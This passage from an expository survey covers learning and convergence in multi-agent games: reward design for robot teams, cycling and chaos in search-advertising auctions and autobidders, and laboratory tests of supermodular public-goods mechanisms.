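Some operators must divide a real sum, such as the cost of a shared network link, and difference rewards rarely add up to it. In the sensor example, they total 14 when the sensors split up but 0 when both watch the better target. They can also add up to more than the team produces. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents produce 14 together, while the three possible pairs produce 11, 8 and 8. The difference rewards are 3, 6 and 6, which add up to 15 because more than one agent gets credit for the same joint gain.

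An agent's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to G when it joins the team, taken over every possible order of joining. These shares always sum to the full team's G. In this example, they are 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67. Shapley values take much more computation than difference rewards. With 20 agents, each share is an average over 524,288 possible groups of other agents, whereas a difference reward needs only two values of G.

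In *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games*, Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) asked which sharing rules guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium. In their model, each agent chooses one or more resources, each resource produces a value that depends on who uses it, and a rule divides that value among the users. They held the value functions fixed and required an equilibrium for every possible set of resources and available actions.

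A rule meets this requirement if and only if it is equivalent to a generalised weighted Shapley value, which can give some agents more weight or priority than others. The rule can apply this formula to a value function other than the real one. Difference rewards qualify because they equal the Shapley values of a transformed function. Every qualifying rule produces a potential game, under a slightly broader definition that allows for the weights. A designer who wants a rule that always works can therefore limit the search to potential games, though a rule for one particular game may not need a potential.

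Dividing rewards into shares that add up exactly to the team's total can lead to a worse result. In the sensor example, the Shapley value divides each target's value equally among the sensors watching it. Both sensors watch the better target because each earns 5 there and would earn only 4 by switching to the other, so the team gets 10 instead of 14. This is still a potential game, but its potential is higher when both watch the better target (15) than when they split up (14).

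Dividing each target's value equally among the sensors that choose it can lose nearly half of the possible total. Suppose n sensors choose between one target worth 1 and n − 1 targets worth slightly less than 1/n each. All of them choose the valuable target, and the team gets 1 out of a possible total that is nearly 2 when n is large. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a general result that, for some value functions, every weighted Shapley rule has some game in which even the best equilibrium achieves only half the possible value. However, machines do not spend their rewards, so an operator who only wants to guide their behaviour can drop the requirement that rewards add up to the team's value and use difference rewards.

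### Escaping a local maximum

When agents improve one at a time, a potential guarantees that they stop, but not that they stop at the best point. Suppose two sensors each choose one of two targets, and only the best reading of each target counts. Sensor 1 gets 10 from the better target, sensor 2 gets 7, and either gets 4 from the other target. The team gets 14 if sensor 1 takes the better target and sensor 2 the other, but 11 if they swap. From the arrangement worth 11, the total would fall to 10 if only sensor 1 switched and to 4 if only sensor 2 switched, so agents that only make improvements stay there.

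Log-linear learning gets out of such traps by allowing occasional mistakes. In each round, one randomly chosen agent revises its action while the others stay put. It picks each available action with probability proportional to exp(β × the reward that action would earn). For any two joint actions a and a′ that differ in one agent's choice,

(chance of moving from a to a′) / (chance of moving back) = exp(β(Φ(a′) − Φ(a))).

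In the long run, the team therefore spends a share of its time at each joint action proportional to exp(βΦ), which favours the highest potential over any lower local maximum. At β = 1, the two sensors spend about 94% of their time at the arrangement worth 14 and 5% at the one worth 11. At β = 10, they spend almost all of their time at the best arrangement, but reaching it from the one worth 11 takes about 88,000 revisions on average, compared with 15 at β = 1. An operator can start with a low β and raise it gradually.

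The outcome with the highest potential is not always the best one, as Garrido-Merchán shows with a stag hunt. Two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 1 and the hare hunter gets 3. The potential is highest when both hunt hare, because hunting hare is safer if the other hunter makes a mistake. At β = 2, log-linear learners hunt hare together 85% of the time and stag together only 12%. Difference rewards based on the combined catch would make the combined catch the potential, and the learners would hunt stag together 98% of the time at the same β.

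Basic log-linear learning requires agents to know the payoff of each alternative action. Tatarenko (2018), in *Stochastic Learning in Potential Games*, notes that some versions use only the payoffs agents receive, but that every version needs a discrete list of actions. For continuous settings, Tatarenko offers one algorithm in which agents exchange information with neighbours and another in which each agent sees only its own action and payoff. Both lead to a local maximum, which may not be the best one.

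Learning rules that use only received payoffs could be used in wind farms, because turbines slow the air for those behind them in ways that are hard to model. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011) proposes such a rule, which needs no communication and leads to an efficient joint action in any game with generic payoffs. In practice, the turbines would have to find that action before the wind changed.

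### When all agents move at once

Taking turns requires some coordination, and without it even the first sensor example can fail. If both sensors start on the better target, they switch back and forth together, like the two drivers on identical roads, and the team averages 7 instead of 14.

In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) studied two-player games whose potential has independent random values. They proved that if the players have enough actions, simultaneous best responses fall into a two-round cycle within 11 rounds with a probability of at least 95%. Each player responds to the other's previous action, so play consists of two separate sequences of alternating best responses, and each sequence reaches its own equilibrium. The players then alternate between two pairs of actions, each made up of one player's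 action from one equilibrium and the other player's action from the other.

With three or four players, simulations gave the opposite result. In games with 50 actions per player, simultaneous best responses usually reached an equilibrium quickly, even when the players' payoffs were highly correlated rather than identical. This method was about a thousand times faster than a standard gradient method, which found slightly better equilibria. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues have no proof of this convergence for three or more players.

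However, a designed team may not resemble a random game. Three identical sensors that start on the same target move back and forth together because they all face the same choice. Random pauses solve this, as they did in the random games that Johnston and colleagues studied. If two sensors each skip any given round with probability one half, they split up after two rounds on average.

### Payoffs for a changing workload

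The examples so far have a fixed task, but in many applications new work arrives while the agents are busy. *Payoff Mechanism Design for Coordination in Multi-Agent Task Allocation Games* (Park and Barreiro-Gomez, 2023) considers a large population of agents divided among several tasks. Each task has a backlog that grows at a constant rate and shrinks as agents work on it. The payoff for a choice is a weighted sum of the backlogs it reduces, and the designer sets the weights so that the backlogs settle at the levels with the lowest cost.

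The convergence proof relies on passivity, an idea from control theory. A passive system cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. Park and Barreiro-Gomez define one energy-like quantity for the agents' choices and another for the backlogs. They choose payoff weights so that any energy one side receives from the other equals the energy the other loses. Total energy falls until both sides stop changing, so it serves as a potential.

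In one simulation, robots handled four tasks with growth rates of 0.05, 0.25, 1 and 2. Minimising the sum of squared backlogs required reward weights of 1.00, 0.66, 0.48 and 0.40, respectively. The slowest-growing task had the highest weight because a few robots could keep its backlog small. Equal weights were best for minimising the largest backlog. In a second simulation, in which sensors tracked targets, reducing three of the four growth rates raised the highest weight from 1.00 to 1.68, so an operator would have to recalculate the weights when the workload changed.

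This method requires more knowledge than difference rewards do. The designer must know how fast the work arrives and how quickly agents complete it, and must write the optimal division of labour into the agents' learning rule as a reference point. The theory assumes a population so large that random variation averages out. It guarantees convergence to the optimum only if the agents give the reference point enough weight, and otherwise only to some equilibrium. In the simulations, the agents reached the optimum with very little weight on the reference point. The numerical method checks the conditions for convergence only at sampled states.

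### Potential-based reward shaping

Potential-based reward shaping is a different technique, despite its name. It speeds up learning by rewarding signs of progress. The designer gives each state s of the environment a value Ψ(s), such as minus the distance to a goal, and adds

γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted additions come to γ^T Ψ(final state) − Ψ(initial state). With γ = 1, a robot that walks in a circle gains nothing.

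As Garrido-Merchán recounts, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that only additions of this form preserve the optimal policies in every environment. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2011 that giving each agent its own Ψ leaves the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent game unchanged, although the agents may learn a different one. Ψ depends on the environment's state, not on all the agents' actions, and shaping does not turn a game into a potential game. A game whose only equilibrium is mixed, such as matching pennies, still has only that equilibrium after shaping.

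### Measuring how close a game is to a potential game

Many designers control only some of the payoffs and cannot create an exact potential. Ozan Candogan and colleagues showed in 2011 how to split any finite game into a potential part, a harmonic part and a non-strategic part. The non-strategic part consists of payoffs that a player cannot affect, such as the term that a difference reward subtracts.

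To find the other two parts, one records how much each possible switch by a single player gains that player. The potential part is the set of gains, derived from a single function, that best fits the recorded gains by least squares. The harmonic part is the remainder and represents pure cycling. Exponential weights never converge in a purely harmonic game.

Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, turn this split into a score between 0 and 1:

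potentialness = size of potential part / (size of potential part + size of harmonic part),

where size is the square root of the sum of squared gains. Suppose that, going once around the four outcomes of a two-by-two game, the movers gain 4, 2, −2 and 0. The gains from a potential would sum to zero, but these sum to 4. The harmonic part is therefore 1 on each switch, and the potential part is 3, 1, −3 and −1. Their sizes are 2 and 4.47, which gives a score of 0.69. Matching pennies scores 0 and the prisoner's dilemma scores 1.

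Bichler and colleagues generated a million random games of each size and ran a version of exponential weights on games with different scores. Learning rarely converged when the score was below 0.4 and mostly did when it was above 0.6. The convergence tests covered only games with a strict pure equilibrium, which were more common at higher scores. Games with similar scores differed considerably in how many starting points led to equilibrium, so the score predicts average behaviour better than the outcome of a particular game.

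The average score falls as players or actions are added. A game with N players has N payoffs for every combination of actions, but a potential has only one number. In random games with many actions, the score is therefore close to 1/(1 + √(N − 1)), which is 0.5 for two players, 0.33 for five and 0.25 for ten. Difference rewards give a score of 1 for any number of agents.

The auction results suggest which rules a designer might change. The all-pay auction, in which losers also pay their bids, had a very low score when bidders knew each other's valuations, and learning failed. First-price auctions, second-price auctions, and contests in which the chance of winning is proportional to spending all scored much higher, and learning converged in all of them. First-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts, so the tendency to cycle comes from the rule that decides who wins, not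 from the choice between these two payment rules. Private information also helped in the all-pay auction. Its score rose as the number of possible valuations grew, and learning converged in versions that had a pure equilibrium.

Bichler and colleagues also changed the score directly by mixing each auction's potential and harmonic parts in different proportions. Above a certain score, a strict pure equilibrium appeared and learning converged. That threshold varied from game to game, so a designer cannot rely on 0.6 as the target for every game.

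The score is also hard to compute for large games because it requires every player's payoff for every combination of actions. The method uses a matrix with one row and one column for each possible switch. With five actions per player, this matrix has 10,000 entries for two players and about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten. A designer could test a small version of an auction or market, but not one with hundreds of participants.

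A game can have a high potentialness score and still lead to a bad outcome. An operator could bring any game's score close to 1 by adding a large enough reward for one fixed action. Learners would then converge on that action whether or not it was useful. Potentialness is therefore more useful for comparing rules that already give acceptable equilibria than as a goal in itself.

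## Search advertising auctions, from bidding robots to autobidders

A search engine that sells advertising sets the rules of its auctions, but unlike the owner of a team of robots, it cannot decide what the bidders want. Overture, which sold advertisements beside search results and became part of Yahoo in 2003, used a payment rule that led to recurring price wars between bidding programs. Search engines later changed the rule, which removed one cause of these cycles but left others. Platforms now often supply the bidding software as well as the auction, and researchers have built example markets in which the bids from such software cycle or become chaotic.

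### A price war between two robots

Overture ran a first-price auction for each keyword. It ranked ads by bid, and advertisers paid their own bid whenever someone clicked on their ad. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, and some used a program to do this. The advertiser set the most it would pay for a click. The program then raised the bid a cent at a time to reach the highest position possible within that limit, and lowered the bid whenever that saved money without losing a position.

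*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) gives an example in which advertiser A values a click at 60 cents, advertiser B values it at 80 cents, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. If A bids 5 cents and B bids 6, A's program then bids 7, B's bids 8, and so on until B bids 60. To regain the top position, A would have to pay 61 cents, more than a click is worth to it, so its program drops to 5 cents, the lowest bid that keeps the second position. B's program then cuts its bid to 6 cents, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle has 54 one-cent rises and two sudden drops, so a chart of the bids looks like a sawtooth. B holds the top position only about half the time, even though it values that position more than A does.

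The programs bid for the top position even when a lower one would be more profitable. Edelman and Ostrovsky use an industry estimate that the second ad gets 77.7% as many clicks as the first. For every 100 clicks available at the top, A could get about 78 in second position at 5 cents each, for a profit of about $43. The top position is more profitable only if it costs less than about 17 cents a click, yet A's program keeps bidding for it up to 60 cents.

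### What the cycles cost

Yahoo gave Edelman and Ostrovsky a record of every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 15, 2002 to June 14, 2003. They found the sawtooth in most keywords and most periods. To estimate its effect on revenue, they compared Overture's auction with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each advertiser the value that the others lose because it takes part. Under VCG, an advertiser does best in a single auction by bidding its true value, whatever the others bid.

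In the two-advertiser example, B would take the top position under VCG. Out of every 100 clicks, it would pay the 5-cent minimum for each of the 78 it could have had in second position and 60 cents, A's value, for each of the other 22, an average of 17 cents a click. For every 100 clicks on the top ad, the platform would collect about $21 from the two advertisers combined, compared with an average of $58 during the price war. When few advertisers compete, robots that overbid can earn a platform more than a stable auction would.

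The data show the same pattern. For the median keyword, VCG revenue would have been only 68% of Overture's actual revenue. For keywords with an average of at least ten bidders, it would have been about 7% higher than Overture's, or 9% higher if every keyword had the same number of searches. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider these keywords the most relevant because the number of bidders on valuable keywords was growing.

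The estimate uses each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for a click. It also assumes that advertisers would bid truthfully under VCG and that clicks fall off by position at the same rate for every keyword. True values may exceed the highest bids, so Edelman and Ostrovsky call their figures lower bounds. The figures are lower bounds only if advertisers would have bid truthfully under VCG, which can't be tested with data from the old auction.

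An earlier draft, Edelman and Ostrovsky's *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2005), estimated that a second-price auction would have raised Overture's revenue by more than 14%, and that a search engine still losing revenue at that rate could gain over $400 million a year. But the calculation assumed that advertisers would bid their true values, which this auction does not always reward. If A and B both bid truthfully, B pays 60 cents per click for the top position and makes $20 per 100 clicks there. By bidding less than A, B could make about $58 in second position. Advertisers who noticed this would lower their bids, and much of the extra revenue could disappear.

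### What the second-price rule fixed

In a generalised second-price auction, ads still rank by bid, but each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser one place below. Search engines also adjust the ranking for how likely each ad is to attract clicks. If B bids 80 cents and A bids 60, B pays 60, and cutting its bid to 61 saves nothing. This removes the reason B had to cut its bid suddenly under the first-price rule. But advertisers must still decide which position to aim for, and each one's bid sets the price for the advertiser above.

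Rankings remained unstable after Google and Yahoo adopted auctions of this kind. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords on both search engines about every seven minutes from March 23 to April 4, 2005. The median time before the top ad changed was 14 minutes on each search engine. Unstable keywords pull this median down because they contribute many more short intervals. On Yahoo, the median was at least 91 minutes for seven of the ten keywords, and Travelocity held the top position for "car rent" throughout. For "mesothelioma", two websites kept replacing each other. Edelman and Ostrovsky did not have the bids, so they could not confirm that price wars caused these changes, and they noted in the 2005 draft that shifts in click rates could explain some of the changes on Google.

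*Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising* (Zhang and Feng, 2011) examines bidding data for one keyword under first-price rules and one under second-price rules. The first-price data came from Yahoo in 2002, and the second-price data came from the Chinese search engine Baidu in 2009. Bids rose gradually and fell suddenly on both platforms. A typical cycle lasted about 29 hours on Yahoo and 8 hours on Baidu.

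One explanation for the second-price cycle is a tactic called bid jamming. An advertiser in second position can bid just below the leader, which raises the leader's price at no cost to the advertiser. If the two value clicks about equally, the leader eventually does better by dropping to the minimum bid, and bids start climbing again. If the leader values clicks much more, it keeps the top position and pays the high price. This explanation depends on advertisers preferring, among equally profitable bids, the one that costs their rival most. That preference makes sense when budgets are limited, because a rival who runs out of money leaves the top position cheap for the rest of the day.

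Zhang and Feng doubt that robots alone caused the cycles, because programs usually check a keyword at fixed intervals and the bids showed no such timing. But they could not rule robots out, and two keywords are too few to show how common the pattern was. Sellers who repeatedly undercut one another can produce an inverted version of the same sawtooth, which economists have documented in petrol prices.

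### A bidding rule that settles

Whether a second-price auction settles also depends on how advertisers choose among bids that win the same position. Cary, Das and colleagues (2007), in *On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions*, studied a rule called balanced bidding. The advertiser first finds the position that would be most profitable if nobody else changed their bid. It then chooses its bid b so that

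clicks in that position × (value − price there) = clicks one position higher × (value − b).

At this bid, the advertiser would not mind if the rival above lowered its bid to just below b, leaving the advertiser with the higher position at a price of b. A higher bid would expose it to a loss if the rival did this, while a lower one would make it easier for the advertiser below to overtake it.

In the earlier example, A targets the second position and bids 17 cents. B targets the top position and bids 49 cents, which the rule sets halfway between B's value and the price. Neither has a reason to change its bid. B pays 17 cents a click and A pays 5, exactly as under VCG. Cary and colleagues show that, in general, balanced bidding has only one resting point and payments there always equal VCG payments.

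They also prove that if one randomly chosen advertiser updates its bid in each round, bids reach this point with probability 1. The proof shows that from any set of bids, some order of updates leads to the resting point, and random updates eventually produce that order. It cannot rely on a quantity that every update improves, because the auction is not a potential game. The proven bound on the time grows exponentially with the number of positions, but bids settled much faster in simulations, including one with ten advertisers that took 329 updates.

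Balanced bidding can cycle if all advertisers update at once. Suppose three positions get clicks in the ratio 3:2:1, and four advertisers value a click at 161, 160, 159 and 100. The advertiser with the lowest value always bids 100. When the other three bid about 130, each finds the top position cheap and raises its bid to about 145. The top position then looks too expensive, so all three target the lowest position and drop their bids back to about 130. Bids can also cycle when advertisers take turns updating in a fixed order. They converge, even with simultaneous updates, in a variant where advertisers never target a position higher than their current one.

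These results cover a single keyword, advertisers with fixed values and no budgets, and bids that everyone can see. A platform cannot make advertisers use balanced bidding, but it could supply some of the randomness by accepting new bids after random delays.

### Breaking budget cycles with random changes to bids

Budgets create another kind of cycle, which the second-price rule does not prevent. *Dynamics of bid optimization in online advertisement auctions* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) analyses advertisers who lower all their bids by a small percentage after a day when their budget runs out, and otherwise raise them by a similar percentage, but never above their true values.

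Suppose two advertisers compete for 1,000 displays of an ad. Each has a daily budget of $500 and values a display at $1. If one bids 50.5 cents and the other 50, the higher bidder wins every auction until it runs out of money near the end of the day. The next day, the two swap bids. They keep alternating indefinitely, and bids stay near 50 cents.

The proposed remedy is for the platform to multiply each bid by e^(−x) before ranking, with a new random x between 0 and δ each time. If one bid is lower than the other by a factor of e^(−d), where d is less than δ, it now wins a share of the displays equal to

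½ × (1 − d/δ)².

With δ = 0.1, a bid about 1% lower wins roughly 40% of the displays instead of none. In the example, the advertisers share the displays almost equally and neither runs out of money, so both raise their bids until the bids settle near $1. The platform's revenue doubles from about $500 to about $1,000 a day. The extra revenue comes from the advertisers, who paid about half of what the displays were worth to them during the cycle and now pay nearly all of it.

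Borgs and colleagues prove that this works for first-price auctions with one ad position per keyword, provided that the daily bid changes are small enough relative to δ. Eventually every advertiser's budget lasts almost all day, and each advertiser either spends most of its budget or bids close to its true value. As δ shrinks, prices approach the unique market equilibrium. For second-price auctions they have only a conjecture, supported by simulations. In 150 randomly generated markets, the random changes made convergence much more likely under both payment rules. They also raised revenue and efficiency in most of the markets, but by only 1.5% to 5% on average. The theorem assumes that advertisers follow the bidding rule and does not show that they would benefit from continuing to use it.

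### When the platform also does the bidding

An autobidder turns an advertiser's goal into bids. Overture's own program was a simple version, with a limit for each keyword. A modern one might try to get as many purchases as possible across many auctions while spending at most $2 per purchase. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) describes such software as the default way to bid in markets like advertising auctions. A platform that provides the autobidder controls both the game and at least some of the learning rules.

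The $2 limit is a return-on-spend constraint. If a click has a 10% chance of leading to a purchase, it is worth 20 cents to the autobidder. The autobidder multiplies the value of every click by a single number m, the bid multiplier, and submits the result as its bid. Its surplus U is the total value of what it wins minus what it pays, and the constraint requires U to be at least zero. In the model, the multiplier changes at the rate

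dm/dt = U.

While there is surplus, the autobidder raises its bids to win more. When it overspends, it lowers them.

In a second-price auction, this leads the autobidder to bid more than a click is worth. In one of Paes Leme and colleagues' examples, an autobidder with m = 1 pays 7 for two items worth 8 in total. A third item is worth 7 but costs 8. Raising m to 7/6 wins that item too, bringing both total value and total payment to 15. A profit-maximising advertiser would refuse the third item, but the autobidder buys it because the average return still meets the target. Bichler and colleagues saw learning converge in second-price auctions, but their bidders maximised profit, so those results do not carry over to these autobidders.

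### Cycles that depend on who competes with whom

Paes Leme and colleagues prove that two autobidders always settle if their multipliers stay bounded and no single item matters much, but the outcome may be lopsided. Suppose two bidders each value their own favourite item at 2 and the other's favourite at 1. Both could use a multiplier of 2 and win their favourites, but this balance is unstable. After a slight disturbance, one multiplier rises until that bidder can win both items, while the other falls to 1.

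Three autobidders can cycle forever. In one example, each bidder competes for its favourite item with one other bidder, who values it less and therefore sets its price. If bidder 1 raises its multiplier, bidder 2 pays more and has to cut back. That makes bidder 3's favourite cheaper, so bidder 3 raises its bids and makes bidder 1's favourite more expensive. Bidder 1 then cuts back, and the sequence repeats with increases and cuts swapped. In simulations of larger rings, those with an odd number of bidders cycled, while those with an even number settled, with high and low multipliers alternating around the ring.

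The multipliers of nine bidders in three linked rings moved quasiperiodically. They combined two oscillations whose periods had an irrational ratio, so the pattern never repeated exactly but was regular enough to forecast. Paes Leme and colleagues also show that autobidders can simulate any logic circuit, which suggests that predicting a large market could be as hard as predicting what a computer will do.

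The first-price rule that kept Overture's robots cycling makes these autobidders settle. A winner who pays its own bid pays m times the value of what it wins, so

U = (1 − m) × value won.

The surplus is positive when m is below 1 and negative when m is above 1, so every multiplier moves to 1 regardless of the competitors. Overture's robots looked for the lowest bid that would hold a position, whereas these autobidders scale all their bids together and stop when they meet their target. The result therefore depends on the bidding rule as well as the auction. Under first-price rules, an advertiser may do better by adjusting each item's bid separately, and the guarantee would no longer apply if advertisers did so.

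A platform might not have to switch completely to first-price auctions. Paes Leme and colleagues simulated two linked rings of three bidders in which winners paid a mixture of their own bid and the next-highest one. The multipliers settled when the weight on the winner's own bid exceeded about 15%.

### Chaos in constructed markets

*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) showed that the same continuous-time rule can also produce chaotic play, which is less orderly than quasiperiodic play. The rule can imitate Chua's circuit, a simple electronic circuit with chaotic currents and voltages.

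The construction controls how a bidder's surplus responds to its own multiplier by setting how many items have each reserve price, the lowest price at which an item will sell. It also needs a way for an increase in one bidder's multiplier to help another bidder, because raising a multiplier normally raises prices for competitors. A helper bidder provides this by keeping its multiplier close to 3 − m, where m is the first bidder's multiplier. When m rises, the helper's multiplier falls, which lowers the price for a third bidder. With enough of these parts, the multipliers can follow the circuit's equations as closely as desired.

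The theorem guarantees that the speeds of change match within any chosen error, but small errors can build up, so it does not by itself prove that the imitation is chaotic. The evidence for chaos is numerical. Anagnostides and colleagues estimate that nearby paths separate at an exponential rate of 0.142, so a small difference grows tenfold about every 16 units of time. They also checked a geometric condition that Zbigniew Galias had used in a computer-assisted proof of chaos in the original circuit, but without the exact error bounds that made his proof rigorous. Smaller learning steps would not remove this chaos because, unlike the chaos in routing games, it does not come from large steps.

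Large steps can also cause chaos in a much simpler market. Take the two bidders and two items from before, with each bidder valuing its favourite at v and the other item at 1. If both start with the same multiplier and update in rounds with learning rate η, then

new m = old m × e^(η(v − old m)).

For v = 2, a multiplier that starts close to 2 settles there if η is below 1. At η = 1.10, it can alternate between 1 and 3. The paper proves Li–Yorke chaos when η is at least 1.61. At η = 1.7, a multiplier of 1.5 becomes 3.5, then 0.27, then 5.1 and then 0.03.

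This example is fragile. The proof assumes that both bidders start with identical multipliers. If the software keeps m at 1 or above, the chaos disappears and play settles into a two-round cycle. That limit is sensible because bidding below value gains nothing in a second-price auction. Simulations of the same market showed no chaos when the software added ηU to the multiplier instead of using the exponential formula.

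All of these markets are constructed examples in which the items and their values stay the same and the autobidders know those values perfectly. The papers show what autobidding can do, but they do not measure how often live auctions cycle or become chaotic.

### Good results from bids that never settle

A platform may care more about which advertisers get the ad space than about whether bids settle. A common measure of how well the space is allocated is liquid welfare, the most that advertisers together would be willing and able to pay for what they win. An advertiser that will pay up to $2 per purchase and gets 100 purchases contributes $200, or $150 if that is its whole budget.

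Anagnostides and colleagues report that Gaitonde and colleagues (2023) and Lucier and colleagues (2024) proved a guarantee for certain bidding rules closely related to the ones above. If every autobidder uses such a rule, liquid welfare is at least half the maximum, whether or not bids converge. Earlier work had proved such a bound only for markets already at equilibrium.

Convergence can produce a worse result than chaos. When bidding converges in the market with two bidders and two items, one bidder can end up winning both items, for a total value of v + 1 instead of the possible 2v. That is 75% of the best total when v = 2 and approaches 50% as v grows. In the chaotic version, the two multipliers stay equal, so each bidder wins its favourite item in every round and the total is always 2v. Average revenue also matches that of the balanced equilibrium. But in another of Anagnostides and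 colleagues' examples, where one autobidder faces reserve prices, chaotic bidding left both average welfare and average revenue far below their equilibrium levels.

Advertisers who check their returns once a month may not notice cycles. Under the continuous-time rule, the average surplus over a period of length T equals the change in the multiplier divided by T. If multipliers stay between 0 and 5, overspending averages at most 0.005 per unit of time over 1,000 units. Advertisers can still miss the target badly on particular days, and those with short campaigns may not benefit from the long-run average.

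These averages are not enough to forecast tomorrow's revenue or the price of one keyword, which requires bids that settle or at least cycle regularly. A platform that runs the autobidders can try smaller steps, a minimum multiplier or a different payment rule, and can test them together before changing the live auction. It has less control over advertisers who use their own software. It could limit them to a few bid changes a day, but Edelman and Ostrovsky warn that this would slow advertisers' response to real changes in demand and might make collusion easier.

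## Laboratory experiments with mechanisms built for learning

The designer of a market or a vote can't control how people learn, only the mechanism, which is the set of rules that turn people's messages into decisions and payments. Many mechanisms have an excellent Nash equilibrium in theory, but when economists paid students to take part in them, some groups came close to it and others never did. The difference seemed to depend on whether the mechanism had a property called supermodularity.

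### Supermodular games

A game is supermodular if each player's gain from raising their action grows, or at least does not shrink, when others raise theirs. Actions must have an order, as prices do, and lie within fixed limits. If each player chooses one number and payoffs are smooth, the condition is

∂²(payoff of i) / ∂(action of i) ∂(action of j) ≥ 0 for every other player j.

An increase that raises a player's payoff when the others choose low actions also raises it when they choose higher ones, so best responses never fall as the others' actions rise. This limits which actions players can end up choosing. Suppose two players each choose a number from 0 to 40. Player 1 does best by matching player 2, and player 2 does best by choosing 12 plus a quarter of player 1's number. Whatever player 1 does, player 2's best response lies between 12 and 22. Once player 2 stays in that range, so does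 player 1, which narrows player 2's range to between 15 and 17.5. Repeating this step narrows it to between 15.75 and about 16.4, and eventually both players end up at 16.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that play in every supermodular game ends up between the smallest and the largest Nash equilibrium, as long as players eventually drop any action that some alternative would have beaten against everything the others did recently. If there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it. Both results hold even if everyone moves at once, which can prevent convergence in potential games, the other main way to achieve stability.

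### Penalties in public-goods experiments

A public good, such as a park, benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so voluntary contributions tend to be too low. Theodore Groves and John Ledyard proposed a remedy in 1977. Each person proposes an addition to the total, and the group buys the sum of the proposals. Everyone pays an equal share of the cost, plus a penalty proportional to the squared distance between their own proposal and the average of the others'. A further adjustment to each person's payment, which depends only on how much the others' proposals differ from one another, keeps total payments equal to the cost. The designer chooses γ, which scales the penalty.

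*The Groves-Ledyard mechanism* (Chen and Plott, 1996) compared a low penalty (γ = 1) with a high one (γ = 100). Four groups of five Caltech students played about 25 paid rounds at each value, and two groups started with the higher one. Students chose their equilibrium proposal 38% of the time under the low penalty and 80% under the high one. Efficiency, the share of the possible total gain that a group achieved, rose only from 91.1% to 97.7%, partly because individual errors can cancel out in the total.

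At γ = 1, four of the five players did best to cut their proposals when the others' total rose, by as much as 0.77 for each extra unit. At γ = 100, all five did best to raise theirs slightly. With these players' preferences, the game is supermodular when γ is at least 18. But the higher penalty also made mistakes reduce players' payoffs more, and Chen and Plott expected people to make fewer mistakes as a result. It also moved the five equilibrium proposals from −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 at γ = 1 to all 1s at γ = 100, an equilibrium that may simply be easier to find.

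In 1998 Yan Chen and Fang-Fang Tang again saw convergence under a high penalty, but not in a different public-goods mechanism designed by Mark Walker. These experiments compared settings that were far apart, so they could not show what happens near the point where a game becomes supermodular.

### Changing the game without moving its equilibrium

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria*, used a mechanism whose equilibrium stays the same when the penalties change. This compensation mechanism, which Hal Varian proposed and John Cheng extended, deals with a producer who harms a neighbour. Player 1, the producer, announces a subsidy p₁ that player 2 will receive for each unit produced. At the same time, player 2 announces a tax p₂ that player 1 will pay on each unit. Player 1 then sees the tax and decides how much to produce, x. Apart from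 a fixed payment to player 1, the payoffs in the experiment were

player 1: 24x − x²/80 − p₂x − α(p₁ − p₂)²
player 2: p₁x − x²/40 − β(p₁ − p₂)².

At the efficient output of 320 units, one more unit would add 16 to player 1's payoff and take 16 from player 2's. Without the mechanism, player 1 would want to make 960 units, although the experiment capped output at 500. In equilibrium both players announce 16 and player 1 produces 320, whatever the values of α and β.

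Player 1 always does best by matching player 2's price. As long as production stays above zero, player 2's best price is

16 + (p₁ − 16) × (β − 20)/(β + 40).

A high subsidy makes player 2 want more production and therefore a lower tax, while the penalty for mismatched prices gives player 2 a reason to raise the tax towards the subsidy. These effects cancel out at β = 20, where player 2's best price is 16 whatever player 1 announces. The game is supermodular when β is 20 or more. At β = 40, the players' best responses are the same as in the example with numbers from 0 to 40.

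Chen and Gazzale recruited 324 University of Michigan students for 27 sessions of 12. Each student kept one role for 60 rounds and played with a randomly chosen partner in each round. The table shows percentages for the last 20 rounds. Someone choosing at random among the 41 possible prices would pick a price of 16 about 2% of the time.

| α | β | Player 1 chose 16 | Player 2 chose 16 | Player 1 chose 15–17 | Player 2 chose 15–17 | Efficiency |
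|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 73 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 30 | 30 | 83 |
| 20 | 18 | 13 | 20 | 46 | 61 | 94 |
| 10 | 20 | 13 | 28 | 37 | 60 | 93 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 28 | 48 | 58 | 90 |
| 20 | 40 | 22 | 32 | 44 | 65 | 96 |

With α at 20, raising β from 0 to 18 or 20 clearly increased equilibrium play. Raising it from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, made no significant difference. Chen and Gazzale conclude that for a designer "close is just as good". Even in the best versions, most prices were not exactly 16. With both penalties low, efficiency was little better than the 68% that players would reach with no mechanism and output at the cap.

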